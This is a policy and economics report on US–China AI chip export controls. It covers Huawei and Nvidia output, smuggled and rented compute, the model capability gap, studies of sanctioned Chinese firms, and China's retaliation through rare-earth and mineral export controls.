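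H100-equivalents are a better unit for AI, though a rough one. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in this unit is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. This ratio ignores memory speed, how well chips work together and software quality. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so Huawei's chips probably trail Nvidia's by more in use than the ratio suggests.

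### How many chips China can make

Huawei's output is a useful guide to what China can do without foreign suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. In computing power, the estimates are equivalent to 880,000 H100s for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% across the uncertainty range. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

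Even this output depends partly on foreign parts. Epoch AI built up the total from the memory that Huawei could obtain:

- 750,000 chips with a slower kind of memory, which Chinese factories can make in quantity;
- 430,000 with foreign high-bandwidth memory, mostly from stocks that Chinese firms built up before the United States restricted it in December 2024;
- 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory;
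- 80,000 with smuggled high-bandwidth memory.

About a third of the chips therefore need foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Epoch AI splits that shortfall into two factors, memory supply and compute per gigabyte of memory. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so the combined gap is nearly 200-fold. By 2028 the memory gap will fall to 11-fold as Chinese memory factories grow, but the gap in compute per gigabyte will rise to 9-fold because Nvidia's chips improve faster, so the combined gap will still be about 100-fold. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines and fits about half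 as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does.

This is some of the clearest evidence that the controls are having an effect. Chinese memory makers would be behind with or without them, but Huawei would not need Chinese memory if it could still buy from Samsung. An earlier Epoch AI article found that the performance gap between individual American and Chinese chips had shrunk from tenfold in 2018 to threefold. The gap has since widened to about sevenfold, and Epoch AI expects it to reach 17.5-fold next year. New number formats make the older and newer figures hard to compare exactly, and part of the change comes from Nvidia's own progress.

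The forecast for 2030 is much less certain. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year if China expands its memory factories very fast. That would be at least 13 times Huawei's 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry wants the country to have 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2030. An exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second. If the ministry counts 16-bit operations, the target equals about 9.9 million H100s for the whole country, and Nvidia will ship more than twice that in 2026 alone.

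Chinese customers currently want more chips than Huawei can make. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei postponed selling AI chips abroad in September 2026 for this reason. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of the Ascend 950DT, the version with better memory, in a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of that version this year, so DeepSeek's plan would use about half of them. Those chips would provide about as much compute as Horinger has now.

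Buying the chips doesn't guarantee that a laboratory can train a leading model on them. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but the two teams could not complete a single training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Chinese chips have since become more useful. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes them running popular models for users and starting to appear in training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Running a finished model is easier than training one because a fault in one chip interrupts a few answers instead of stopping thousands of other chips.

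### The H200s that stayed in Hong Kong

Chinese companies could have had more compute in 2026 than they got. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of the $107.6 billion it earned from data centres that quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why or say whether sales would resume.

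Chinese technology firms still appear to want American chips, despite weak sales. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that there was demand from these firms, but about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not allow large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Prices also suggest a shortage. By late October, a seller in mainland China was quoting roughly three times the previous year's price for a server with eight of the chips, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026), though possibly nobody paid that price.

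An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong amount to 600,000 H100-equivalents. That is about two-thirds of everything Huawei will make in 2026, or more than seven sites like Horinger. Part of the current compute gap is therefore Beijing's choice, not a direct result of American denial. It may still be an indirect result of the US controls, if Beijing is protecting Huawei's market because it expects Washington to cut off supplies again.

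Larger sales could have changed the balance quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more AI compute than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

### Diverted and rented chips

Figures for official sales and Chinese production leave out the Nvidia chips that reach China illegally. Investigators mostly see failed smuggling attempts, so estimates of the total have wide ranges. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

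The case of Megaspeed, the Singapore company in the Jensen Huang scandal, suggests that individual schemes can be large. Nvidia says it cut the company off in 2025, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips afterwards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). These imports into Southeast Asia do not prove that the chips went on to China. However, on 8 December US prosecutors charged an executive linked to Megaspeed with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips to China (*CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips*, 2026). No court has ruled on the charges.

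Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000, and each one counts as about 2.5 H100s. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy 62,500 B300s, or about 156,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice as much compute as Horinger has. The real figure is probably lower, since servers contain other expensive parts and some of the chips may have been older. Even so, one alleged scheme could have moved as much compute as one of China's largest data centres holds.

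Enforcement has been patchy too. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) found that institutions blacklisted by the US government still obtained the chips. Rhodium Group cites reports that officials delayed action against Megaspeed for months. The Commerce Department added it and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List on 23 November, after the scandal broke.

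*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an article from May 2026, concludes that researchers know reasonably well how many chips China makes and buys, but not how many it rents. Cloud companies do not publish the figure and apparently do not give it to the US government. The rented chips could include Nvidia's newest, which the US government did not allow anyone to sell to China. Estimates that count only the chips inside China therefore overstate the gap in computing power between the two countries for the period before the remote access rule of November 2026.

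### Rhodium's two futures

Rhodium Group tries to combine all these sources. It estimates that the United States has 6 or 7 times as much installed compute as Chinese firms have available, including what they rent. Epoch AI finds a much larger gap, about 25 times, between Nvidia and Huawei because it compares one year's production by the two companies. That comparison leaves out Chinese firms' older Nvidia chips, rented and diverted chips, and chips from other Chinese designers. It also includes chips that Nvidia sells outside the United States.

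To make the previous estimates of the gap under two American policies easier to compare, the table gives Chinese firms' compute as a percentage of the US total, with Rhodium's ratio in brackets.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, Chinese chip output grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional: rental through US cloud companies | 14% (7 times) | 20% (5 times) | 33% (3 times) |
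| Strict enforcement, no H200 licences | 8% (12 times) | 6% (17 times) | 20% (5 times) |

In the short run, American policy matters most. Strict enforcement doubles the gap between US and Chinese compute from 6 to 12 times in 2027, since China cannot build new chip and memory factories that quickly. By 2030, Chinese production matters just as much. If it grows slowly, choosing strict enforcement over allowing rental cuts Chinese compute by a factor of 3.4, from a fifth of the US total to a seventeenth. Under strict enforcement, fast rather than slow growth in Chinese production raises Chinese compute by the same factor. Once smuggling, rental and licensed sales have all stopped, little else affects the outcome, and Rhodium calls domestic production the "dominant variable".

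Washington has some influence over that variable too, through its controls on memory and chip-making machines. Epoch AI's forecasts fit the slow column until about 2028, when Huawei would still be making only around a million H100-equivalents a year from Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Later years are much harder to forecast because they depend on factories that have not opened yet. Rhodium thinks Washington is more likely to take a muddled path between the two policies than to follow either consistently, partly because American officials worry about Chinese retaliation.

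### How many months behind?

The United States leads in model capability as well as computing power, according to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from the results of many tests. Every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The number of months China is behind depends on the method, because companies release models at irregular intervals. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to deal with this. Suppose the best American model scored 140 in January, a new one scored 150 in June, and a Chinese model scores 146 in September. The Chinese model is three months behind the better June model and eight months behind the weaker January model. A straight line between the two American scores,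 the kind of smoothed comparison scaling01 prefers, passes 146 in April, which makes the gap five months.

Epoch AI's own figures show how much the choice can matter. It found that the best open-weight models (those that anyone may download, and the strongest of which are now Chinese) had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026, with a gap of 8 index points, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, 8 points would take

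8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months.

The difference could come from faster progress in 2026 or the timing of particular releases, but it is nearly as large as the four-month gap.

Other estimates fall in a similar range. A US government evaluation in May 2026 put Chinese models about eight months behind, according to the discussion thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. A Mozilla report in September put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

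Some comparisons use percentages instead. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford's AI Index reported that the gap had "effectively closed" when the best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence still found a gap of 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. It is hard to tell from a percentage how far ahead a country is, because on an easy test where both countries' models score above 90%, the gap can't be large however different the models are.

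Harder tests can show a much bigger difference. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and claimed that it was comparable to the best American models, including Claude Fable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire said it was probably the most capable Chinese model but pointed to a joint American and British government test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on that test, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

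Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, which may be why Chinese models do worse on private ones. A participant in the May discussion was more suspicious, saying that American models do best on tests only the US government can run. British involvement in the Kimi K3 test weakens that suspicion, though Britain is not neutral. If the result is right, the American lead is largest in the area where a small lead is most likely to be dangerous.

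### Why so little distance with so much less compute?

Most of a country's AI compute goes to running finished models for users and testing new ideas, rather than to training its best model. A Chinese laboratory can therefore concentrate its chips on one excellent model and score nearly as well as American models, while China as a whole serves fewer users and runs fewer experiments. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year while the United States kept its advantage in total compute. That advantage should matter more if AI agents do a growing share of the research, since each additional agent needs chips.

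A large compute gap also translates into fewer months than one might expect. Suppose that leading developers use four times as much compute each year, and that better methods make each unit of compute three times as productive. Epoch AI has estimated growth of roughly this size for recent years. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. If both countries keep up that pace and compute is the only difference between them, a country with a gap of G is behind by

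12 × ln G ÷ ln 12 months.

For a sevenfold gap, this gives a lag of 9.4 months, not far from the seven months that Epoch AI measured. With Rhodium's figures for 2030, the lag would be about 5 months at a threefold gap and 14 months at a seventeenfold gap. These estimates are very rough, and the same gap would produce a shorter lag if progress sped up. But they suggest that a difference in chip policy could change the lag by roughly half a year, which is a lot of time for anyone who wants to use the lead for safety work.

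The calculation leaves out two ways a follower can make up for a shortage of chips. The first is greater efficiency, which a shortage gives engineers a reason to pursue. Bloomberg Intelligence describes American laboratories as using plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese firms accept somewhat lower performance for a much smaller computing bill. But Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods, and American developers can use the same methods on more chips, so efficiency may not close the gap for good.

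The other is distillation, which lets a developer skip some of the expensive work of working out what good answers look like. The commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, lists the outputs of American models as one of three things that kept Chinese companies close, along with smuggled and rented chips. Nobody has a good measure of how much distillation contributed, because the answers are obtained through accounts that look ordinary and developers that used them have little reason to admit it.

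The case for chip controls depends heavily on how much of the gap such copying closes. In Gan's model, where the follower catches up mostly by copying, halving the growth of its research capacity set it back only 1.3 months. In the calculation above, which considers only compute, halving the follower's compute puts it 3.3 months further behind. The actual effect could be anywhere between these two figures, or outside that range if a chip shortage also leaves a laboratory with too little compute to use what it copies.

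### China without the controls

Nvidia's revenue gives a rough idea of how much more computing power China's AI sector might have bought if Washington had never restricted chips. In November 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and the other destinations covered by that year's new rules had provided about 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. A 20% share of that revenue in the quarter to October 2026 would have been about $21.5 billion, nine times what Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China. Together with Huawei's shortage of memory, this makes it very likely that the restrictions have widened the compute gap.

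It is harder to say by how much. Chinese buyers may have been stocking up before the 2023 rules, which would make the 20% too high. American companies have also increased their spending so quickly that Chinese firms might not have kept pace even if they had been free to buy; Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by 110% in a year. Beijing might have restricted imports anyway to help its own chip makers, whose work on AI chips began years before the current boom, as Hugging Face notes. And without the controls, some of the money and engineers now going into Ascend chips would presumably have gone elsewhere, so one can't estimate what China would have had by adding Nvidia's lost sales to Huawei's present output.

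There is no before-and-after comparison for models, because Epoch AI's measurements of the gap start in 2023, when the first controls were already in force. Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind since then, and recent estimates of four months don't suggest that the gap has grown. The controls may have failed, or they may have kept Chinese models from catching up. Some of their effect may not have appeared yet, because the chips that Chinese companies bought legally in 2022 and 2023 still work.

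Better evidence may come in the next year or two. Parekh writes that Washington and the American laboratories moved in November 2026 to block smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once, and he describes the American lead as growing from 3–6 months to nine months. Researchers can't measure that growth yet, because the models Chinese companies released in November had finished training before the change. If later Chinese models do fall further behind, researchers will have trouble telling which of the three measures caused it.

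## Studies of firms and patents under export controls

Huawei's research spending grew more slowly after the US government put the company on the Entity List. Spending had grown by 70% in the three years before 2018, according to figures in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025). It then grew by 59% in the four years from 2018, the last full year before the listing, to 2022. The later increase doesn't by itself show that denying a company technology makes it build its own, and nobody can tell from Huawei's accounts alone whether growth would have slowed without the listing.

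Economists address this problem by comparing companies affected by a control with similar companies that were not. Suppose listed firms raise their research spending from 100 to 130 while similar unlisted firms raise theirs from 100 to 120. The estimated effect of the listing is the difference between the two increases, 10. This design, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have grown equally without the control, so researchers check whether they grew equally in earlier years. The design misses any effect that both groups share equally. If the controls led all Chinese companies to buy from local suppliers, listed and unlisted firms would change by the same amount, and the estimated effect would be zero.

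### What American suppliers lost

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is one of the most thorough of these studies and covers the American side of the trade. It uses a database of business relationships to identify the American suppliers of the 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes on the Entity List and two smaller US lists.

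They first measured how far each supplier's share price moved beyond what the wider market would predict. Across 250 announcements between 2010 and 2022, which affected 156 suppliers, prices fell by an extra 2.5% over the following 20 days. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, for a combined loss of about $130 billion. Those figures reflect what investors expected, but the companies' accounts also show that their businesses shrank. Compared with exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6%. Banks also cut their term loans, charged them higher interest and set shorter repayment periods.

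The suppliers pulled back from Chinese customers that were not on any list. They ended 50% to 75% more of these relationships than comparable exporters did and started 60% to 68% fewer new ones in China, perhaps because they feared that a customer would pass the goods on or be listed next. In the three years after the controls, they gained no significant number of extra customers in the United States or in friendly countries.

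Other companies took over some of the business. Crosignani and colleagues found that the Chinese targets replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed, and that revenue rose at their existing suppliers outside the United States. Investors seem to have expected this. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* reports that American suppliers' shares fell by 2.93% after a listing, while Chinese suppliers' shares rose by 3.48%. Controls on exports to Russia also hurt American firms. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau paper, found that when Washington imposed them in 2014, the affected firms also exported less of other products and to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

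Critics of the controls worry that companies with lower sales will do less research and the American lead will shrink. The evidence that lost sales have this effect is thin. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in the suppliers' capital spending, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study by Andreas Schumacher that found no harm to innovation across thirty firms. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, replied to one of the New York Fed researchers in *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?* The reply accepts that the controls reduce sales but considers it far more damaging if foreign competitors fill the gap. AI chip makers probably don't lack replacement buyers today, since Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year in which it sold little to China.

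### Chinese importers after the rule of 2007

The best evidence that export controls encourage the target country to innovate comes from a rule unrelated to AI. In 2006 BIS proposed to restrict exports to China of 77 categories of goods with military uses, such as certain electronics and machinery. It dropped 18 of them before the rule took effect in June 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported goods in the 59 remaining categories with firms that had imported goods only in the 18 dropped categories.

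The controls restricted supply as intended. Relative to the comparison group, the affected firms' imports of controlled goods fell by about 90% from the United States and by 55% from the world as a whole, so other countries did not make up the loss. But the firms' research spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Applications rose by 65% in technologies related to the controlled goods and by 42% in others. Private companies drove these increases, which lasted until the data end in 2013.

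Liu and colleagues also studied Chinese companies that made the controlled goods and sold them to the affected firms. These suppliers' related patent applications rose by 361% from a very low base. The increase was about 0.07 applications per firm per year, which implies that the average went from one application a year for every 50 firms to one for every 11.

Some of these findings are more fragile than others. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm to a very similar one, the rise in patents remained statistically significant but the rise in research spending did not. Their supplier data begin in 2014, so some of the suppliers may have entered the business because of the controls. BIS also kept the goods that mattered most to the military and dropped those that mattered less. In 2006 Beijing began a 15-year plan to promote home-grown technology, and if the plan favoured the same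 strategic goods, these firms would have done more research even without the American rule. Checking earlier years could not rule this out, because the plan was only a year old when the rule took effect.

The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4% relative to the comparison group. Their additional research was a response to a loss, and the study does not establish whether they ever made up for it.

### Firms on the Entity List

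Studies of the Entity List, which names particular firms instead of goods, disagree even about the direction of the effect. In the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) counted patents. Hayakawa and Yang measured research spending by companies listed on China's stock exchanges, as did *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) used the accounts of public and private companies. All three work for MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government.

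| Study | Firms | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Firms that were patenting, added 2013–2019 | Patents −10%, or −14% when weighted by citations |
| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | Stock-market manufacturers | Research intensity +17% in the next year |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Stock-market firms, added 2018–2022 | Research spending unchanged, total assets −6%, state subsidies +23% |
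| Albertson and colleagues | 149 firms, data for 2012–2024 | Revenue −58%, employees −33%, total assets −36% |

Cao and colleagues found that the fall in patents came entirely from firms that had worked with inventors in the United States, and that those partnerships shrank after the listing. Firms without American partners showed no fall, and some began to patent more often. If that is right, losing collaborators held these companies back, and a ban on chip sales alone might not have the same effect.

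This also helps explain why the World Bank result is the opposite of the one for 2007. Many of the firms in the earlier study were ordinary manufacturers that had lost an imported part, and some applied for their first patent. Cao and colleagues studied firms that already patented regularly. They also counted only full invention patents, whereas Liu and colleagues included utility models, a cheaper kind of patent that Chinese officials examine lightly.

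The dispute over research spending is partly about a ratio. Earlier studies divided research spending by total assets, and Hayakawa and Yang point out that this ratio goes up when a firm shrinks. If assets fall by 6% and research spending stays the same, the ratio rises by

1 ÷ 0.94 − 1 ≈ 6.4%.

That is less than half of the 17% in the table, so shrinking assets may explain some of the increase but probably not all. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, which uses data for 2017 to 2022, also reports more research spending and patent applications after a listing. Hayakawa and Yang's results are tentative because even the fall in assets was no longer significant with a second statistical method, and they could follow firms for only about a year after listing.

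Hayakawa and Yang found that US officials were more likely to list firms that were more productive or already received larger subsidies. The study therefore matched listed firms with unlisted ones that looked similar on such measures. But officials may list a company because they know about a promising military project that does not appear in its accounts. Such a company might have spent more on research even if it had not been listed.

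The rise in subsidies makes the results harder to interpret. A company that keeps up its research after losing American suppliers may be responding to the loss or spending government money. Firms that faced a presumption of denial received more subsidies, while those under case-by-case review built up inventories. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* found that state-owned firms led the increase in patents among listed firms' suppliers and competitors, which also suggests that government policy played a large part. The distinction may not matter much to Washington, since Beijing would probably help the next listed firm too, but it does matter for how long the effect lasts. Hayakawa and Yang found that subsidies rose only in the year of listing, and they doubt that Beijing can afford to support a growing list of companies.

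Albertson and colleagues report losses that are surprisingly large for a rule that restricts what a firm may buy, not what it may sell. Worse components may have made the firms' products less attractive, or customers may have avoided a listed supplier. The data also can't rule out that some firms moved business to new companies that were not on the list. The researchers found enough data for only 149 of 1,227 listed Chinese firms, and required at least three years of accounts after the listing. The sample would therefore miss firms that collapsed quickly, which weakens the finding that listing did not threaten firms' solvency.

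### More patents or better chips?

None of these studies measures how good a company's chips are. A patent application describes an idea that the applicant considers new, but a factory may never be able to make it at a reasonable cost. Weighting patents by citations helps, and Liu and colleagues found that granted patents rose as well as applications. But neither citations nor grants measure how many faulty chips a production line makes.

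Patent counts can also change for reasons unrelated to technical progress. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American companies filed 12% to 40% fewer patents in China in the restricted fields, relative to other fields. Chinese companies filed fewer abroad, perhaps because they expected to sell less in the United States. Both groups may have been inventing as much as before but saw less reason to patent their inventions abroad. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) traces the scientific phrases in 6.7 million Chinese patents to papers from different countries. This measures dependence on American science better than patent counts do, but it doesn't capture chip factories' dependence on foreign machines.

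The chip rules since October 2022 are harder to study with company data, because they cover all of China and leave no unaffected Chinese chip makers for comparison. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a European Commission working paper, therefore compares trade in restricted and unrestricted products, up to August 2024. American exports of the targeted chips to China fell by about 21%, though that estimate is only weakly significant. Exports of chip-making equipment to China from the other countries in the study rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year. They rose by 139% from the European Union and 65% from Japan, but fell by 38% from Taiwan.

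China first responded to losing chips by buying more chipmaking machines from countries that had not yet restricted their sale. Part of the increase was probably stockpiling before the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 took effect. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that wants tighter limits on such sales, says in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that China has several hundred deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet. It expects them to print millions of high-end logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations) in 2026. Huawei is short of the memory it needs to turn these dies into AI chips, but printing them is still progress, although that progress relies on foreign equipment and would not show up in a study of patents.

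Market share is also a poor measure of quality. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection that domestic chips will make up half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Their share can rise without any improvement in the chips if foreign chips are kept out of the market.

State support for China's chip industry predates the controls. Naura, a leading Chinese maker of chip-making equipment, received $1.3 billion in 2021, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. In September 2023, Beijing raised its tax credit for chip research by 20%, The Diplomat reported in *China Boosts Semiconductor Subsidies as US Tightens Restrictions*. Yet ChinaTalk found that government and private investment in Chinese equipment makers dropped sharply in 2022, a year of lockdowns, and recovered only slightly in 2023, so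 the October 2022 controls did not set off a surge of investment in these firms in their first year.

None of the company studies covers the changes that matter most for AI now. Only Albertson and colleagues have data beyond 2023, and their results mostly concern firms listed by 2021 because they required three years of accounts after a listing. No comparable estimate exists yet for the H20 and H200 reversals, and it is far too early for one on the limits on rented compute.

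### China's rare earth restrictions of 2010

In 2010, after a diplomatic dispute with Japan, China itself restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, electric motors and lasers. Some prices rose by as much as 4,500%, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, compared industries that use a lot of rare earths with those that use few. Outside China, the heavy users increased their rare-earth-related innovation and their exports more than the others did.

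The mechanism depends on rare earths being hard to replace. Suppose a motor needs $10 worth of them and the price rises fivefold. The manufacturer can't leave them out, so it now pays $50 per motor. An invention that halves the amount needed now saves $25 per motor instead of $5, so research that was not worth doing becomes profitable. In the economic model that Alfaro and colleagues fitted to the data, this kind of innovation made up for the welfare losses from the restrictions.

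The rare earth case supports the claim that denial encourages innovation, and Chinese subsidies cannot explain the result because China was not the target. Whether the finding applies to chips is less clear. Many of the companies that adapted were already among the best in the world at what they made and had lost only an input, while Chinese chip makers are behind in their own field and have lost access to chipmaking equipment. A closer parallel is a Chinese AI laboratory that learns to train a good model on fewer chips, since it too is saving on a scarce input. Such savings reduce dependence without ending it. China still produces over 90% of the world's rare earths, and in 2025 it was able to use them against the United States.

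## How governments responded to each restriction

Governments announce most of their retaliation, so it is easier to trace than a company's decision to do more research. China's strongest means of retaliating is its control over raw materials. It produces almost all of the world's gallium, which is used in radar and fast chargers, and refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths. Between July 2023 and October 2025, China announced at least eight sets of export controls on such minerals or on the technology for processing them. Several came within days of an American or allied restriction.

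If China acted soon after a restriction, the timing alone doesn't prove that the restriction was the cause. The evidence is stronger if the Chinese government named the restriction as its reason or aimed its action at the country responsible. It is weaker if a tariff came in the same week, or if officials must have spent months drafting the measure.

| Restriction | Chinese response | Days between | Case that one caused the other |
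|---|---|---|---|
| US chip rule, 7 October 2022 | Complaint to the World Trade Organization | 66 | Certain, since the complaint was about the rule |
| Dutch limits on chipmaking machines, 30 June 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | 3 | Fairly strong |
| US chip rule, 17 October 2023 | Licences for graphite | 3 | Moderate |
| US rule on memory and chip tools, 2 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | 1 | Very strong |
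| US tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | 2 | Very strong for tariffs, weak for chips |
| US ownership rule, 30 September 2025 | Much wider rare earth controls | 9 | Strong for the timing, weaker for the contents |
| US telecoms restrictions since late 2025 | Drone controls and other measures, August 2026 | Months | Strong, but chips were not the issue |
| US remote access rule, 16 November 2026 | A threat of countermeasures | 1 | Certain for the threat |

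### From a complaint to a ban

Beijing's first formal response to the October 2022 rule was the trade complaint, which changed nothing. In May 2023, Beijing barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying from Micron, the American memory-chip maker, citing security flaws that it did not describe.

Three days after the Dutch government published its licence requirement for advanced lithography machines, China's commerce ministry announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from August. The ministry denied targeting any country, and the requirement applied to exports to every country. But Wei Jianguo, a former vice-minister of commerce, told the state newspaper China Daily that the controls were only a start and that China would go further if the restrictions on its technology continued. Janet Yellen, then the US Treasury secretary, was due in Beijing that week,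 so officials may have timed the announcement for her visit as much as for the Dutch rule.

China's motive for the graphite export licences it announced in October 2023 is less clear. The announcement came three days after BIS tightened its chip rules, but graphite is used mainly in batteries, and the European Union had just opened an investigation into subsidies for Chinese electric cars. China may have been responding to the EU, the United States or both.

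There is much less doubt that China was retaliating in December 2024. One day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States alone and warned companies in other countries not to pass them on. Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), a translated Voice of America report, notes that observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for the expanded chip restrictions.

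In just under two years, Chinese retaliation had grown from a legal complaint to a ban on exports to the United States. The ban did not yet hurt the United States much. The US Geological Survey had estimated that losing all Chinese gallium and germanium would cost the American economy about $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01 per cent of its annual output. BIS published the Diffusion Rule six weeks after the ban.

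### Rare earths and the first trade

Rare earths gave Beijing more leverage, which it first used in response to US tariffs. President Trump announced tariffs on nearly all countries on 2 April 2025. Two days later China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures. Within weeks carmakers were short of magnets, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week in May.

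The United States and China agreed to lower their tariffs on 12 May. The next day, however, the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American law. China protested and continued to issue rare earth licences slowly. In late May, the United States stopped sales of chip design software to China. After talks in London in June, China sped up licensing, and the United States allowed the software sales again in early July.

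Later that month the US government promised Nvidia licences for the H20, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the deal on magnets. American officials had long insisted they would not trade export controls for commercial favours, so the reversal showed the Chinese government that withholding minerals could get a chip control loosened.

The United States responded to the shortage of rare earth magnets by supporting domestic production, much as China had done when it lost access to chips. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought $400 million of shares in MP Materials, the main American rare earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years.

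### From the ownership rule to the truce

Relations seemed to be improving in September 2025. Negotiators met in Madrid mid-month, and the two presidents spoke by telephone on 19 September. Then, on 30 September, BIS published its ownership rule, formally the Affiliates Rule. Until then, a firm on the Entity List could often keep buying American goods through an unlisted subsidiary. Under the new rule, any company at least half owned by listed firms would also count as listed. Stakes were added together, so a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 25% by another would be covered.

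On 9 October China's commerce ministry announced its widest mineral controls yet. It added five more rare earths to its list and claimed authority over goods made in other countries, in effect copying the American foreign direct product rule. A magnet factory in Vietnam, for example, would have needed a Chinese licence to export anything in which Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the value. The ministry also planned to review case by case any rare earths meant for making chips at 14 nanometres or finer, or for AI with possible military uses.

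Trump replied the next day by threatening an extra 100% tariff and controls on "critical software" from 1 November. He also wrote that there now seemed to be no reason to meet Xi Jinping. The American stock market had its worst day in six months.

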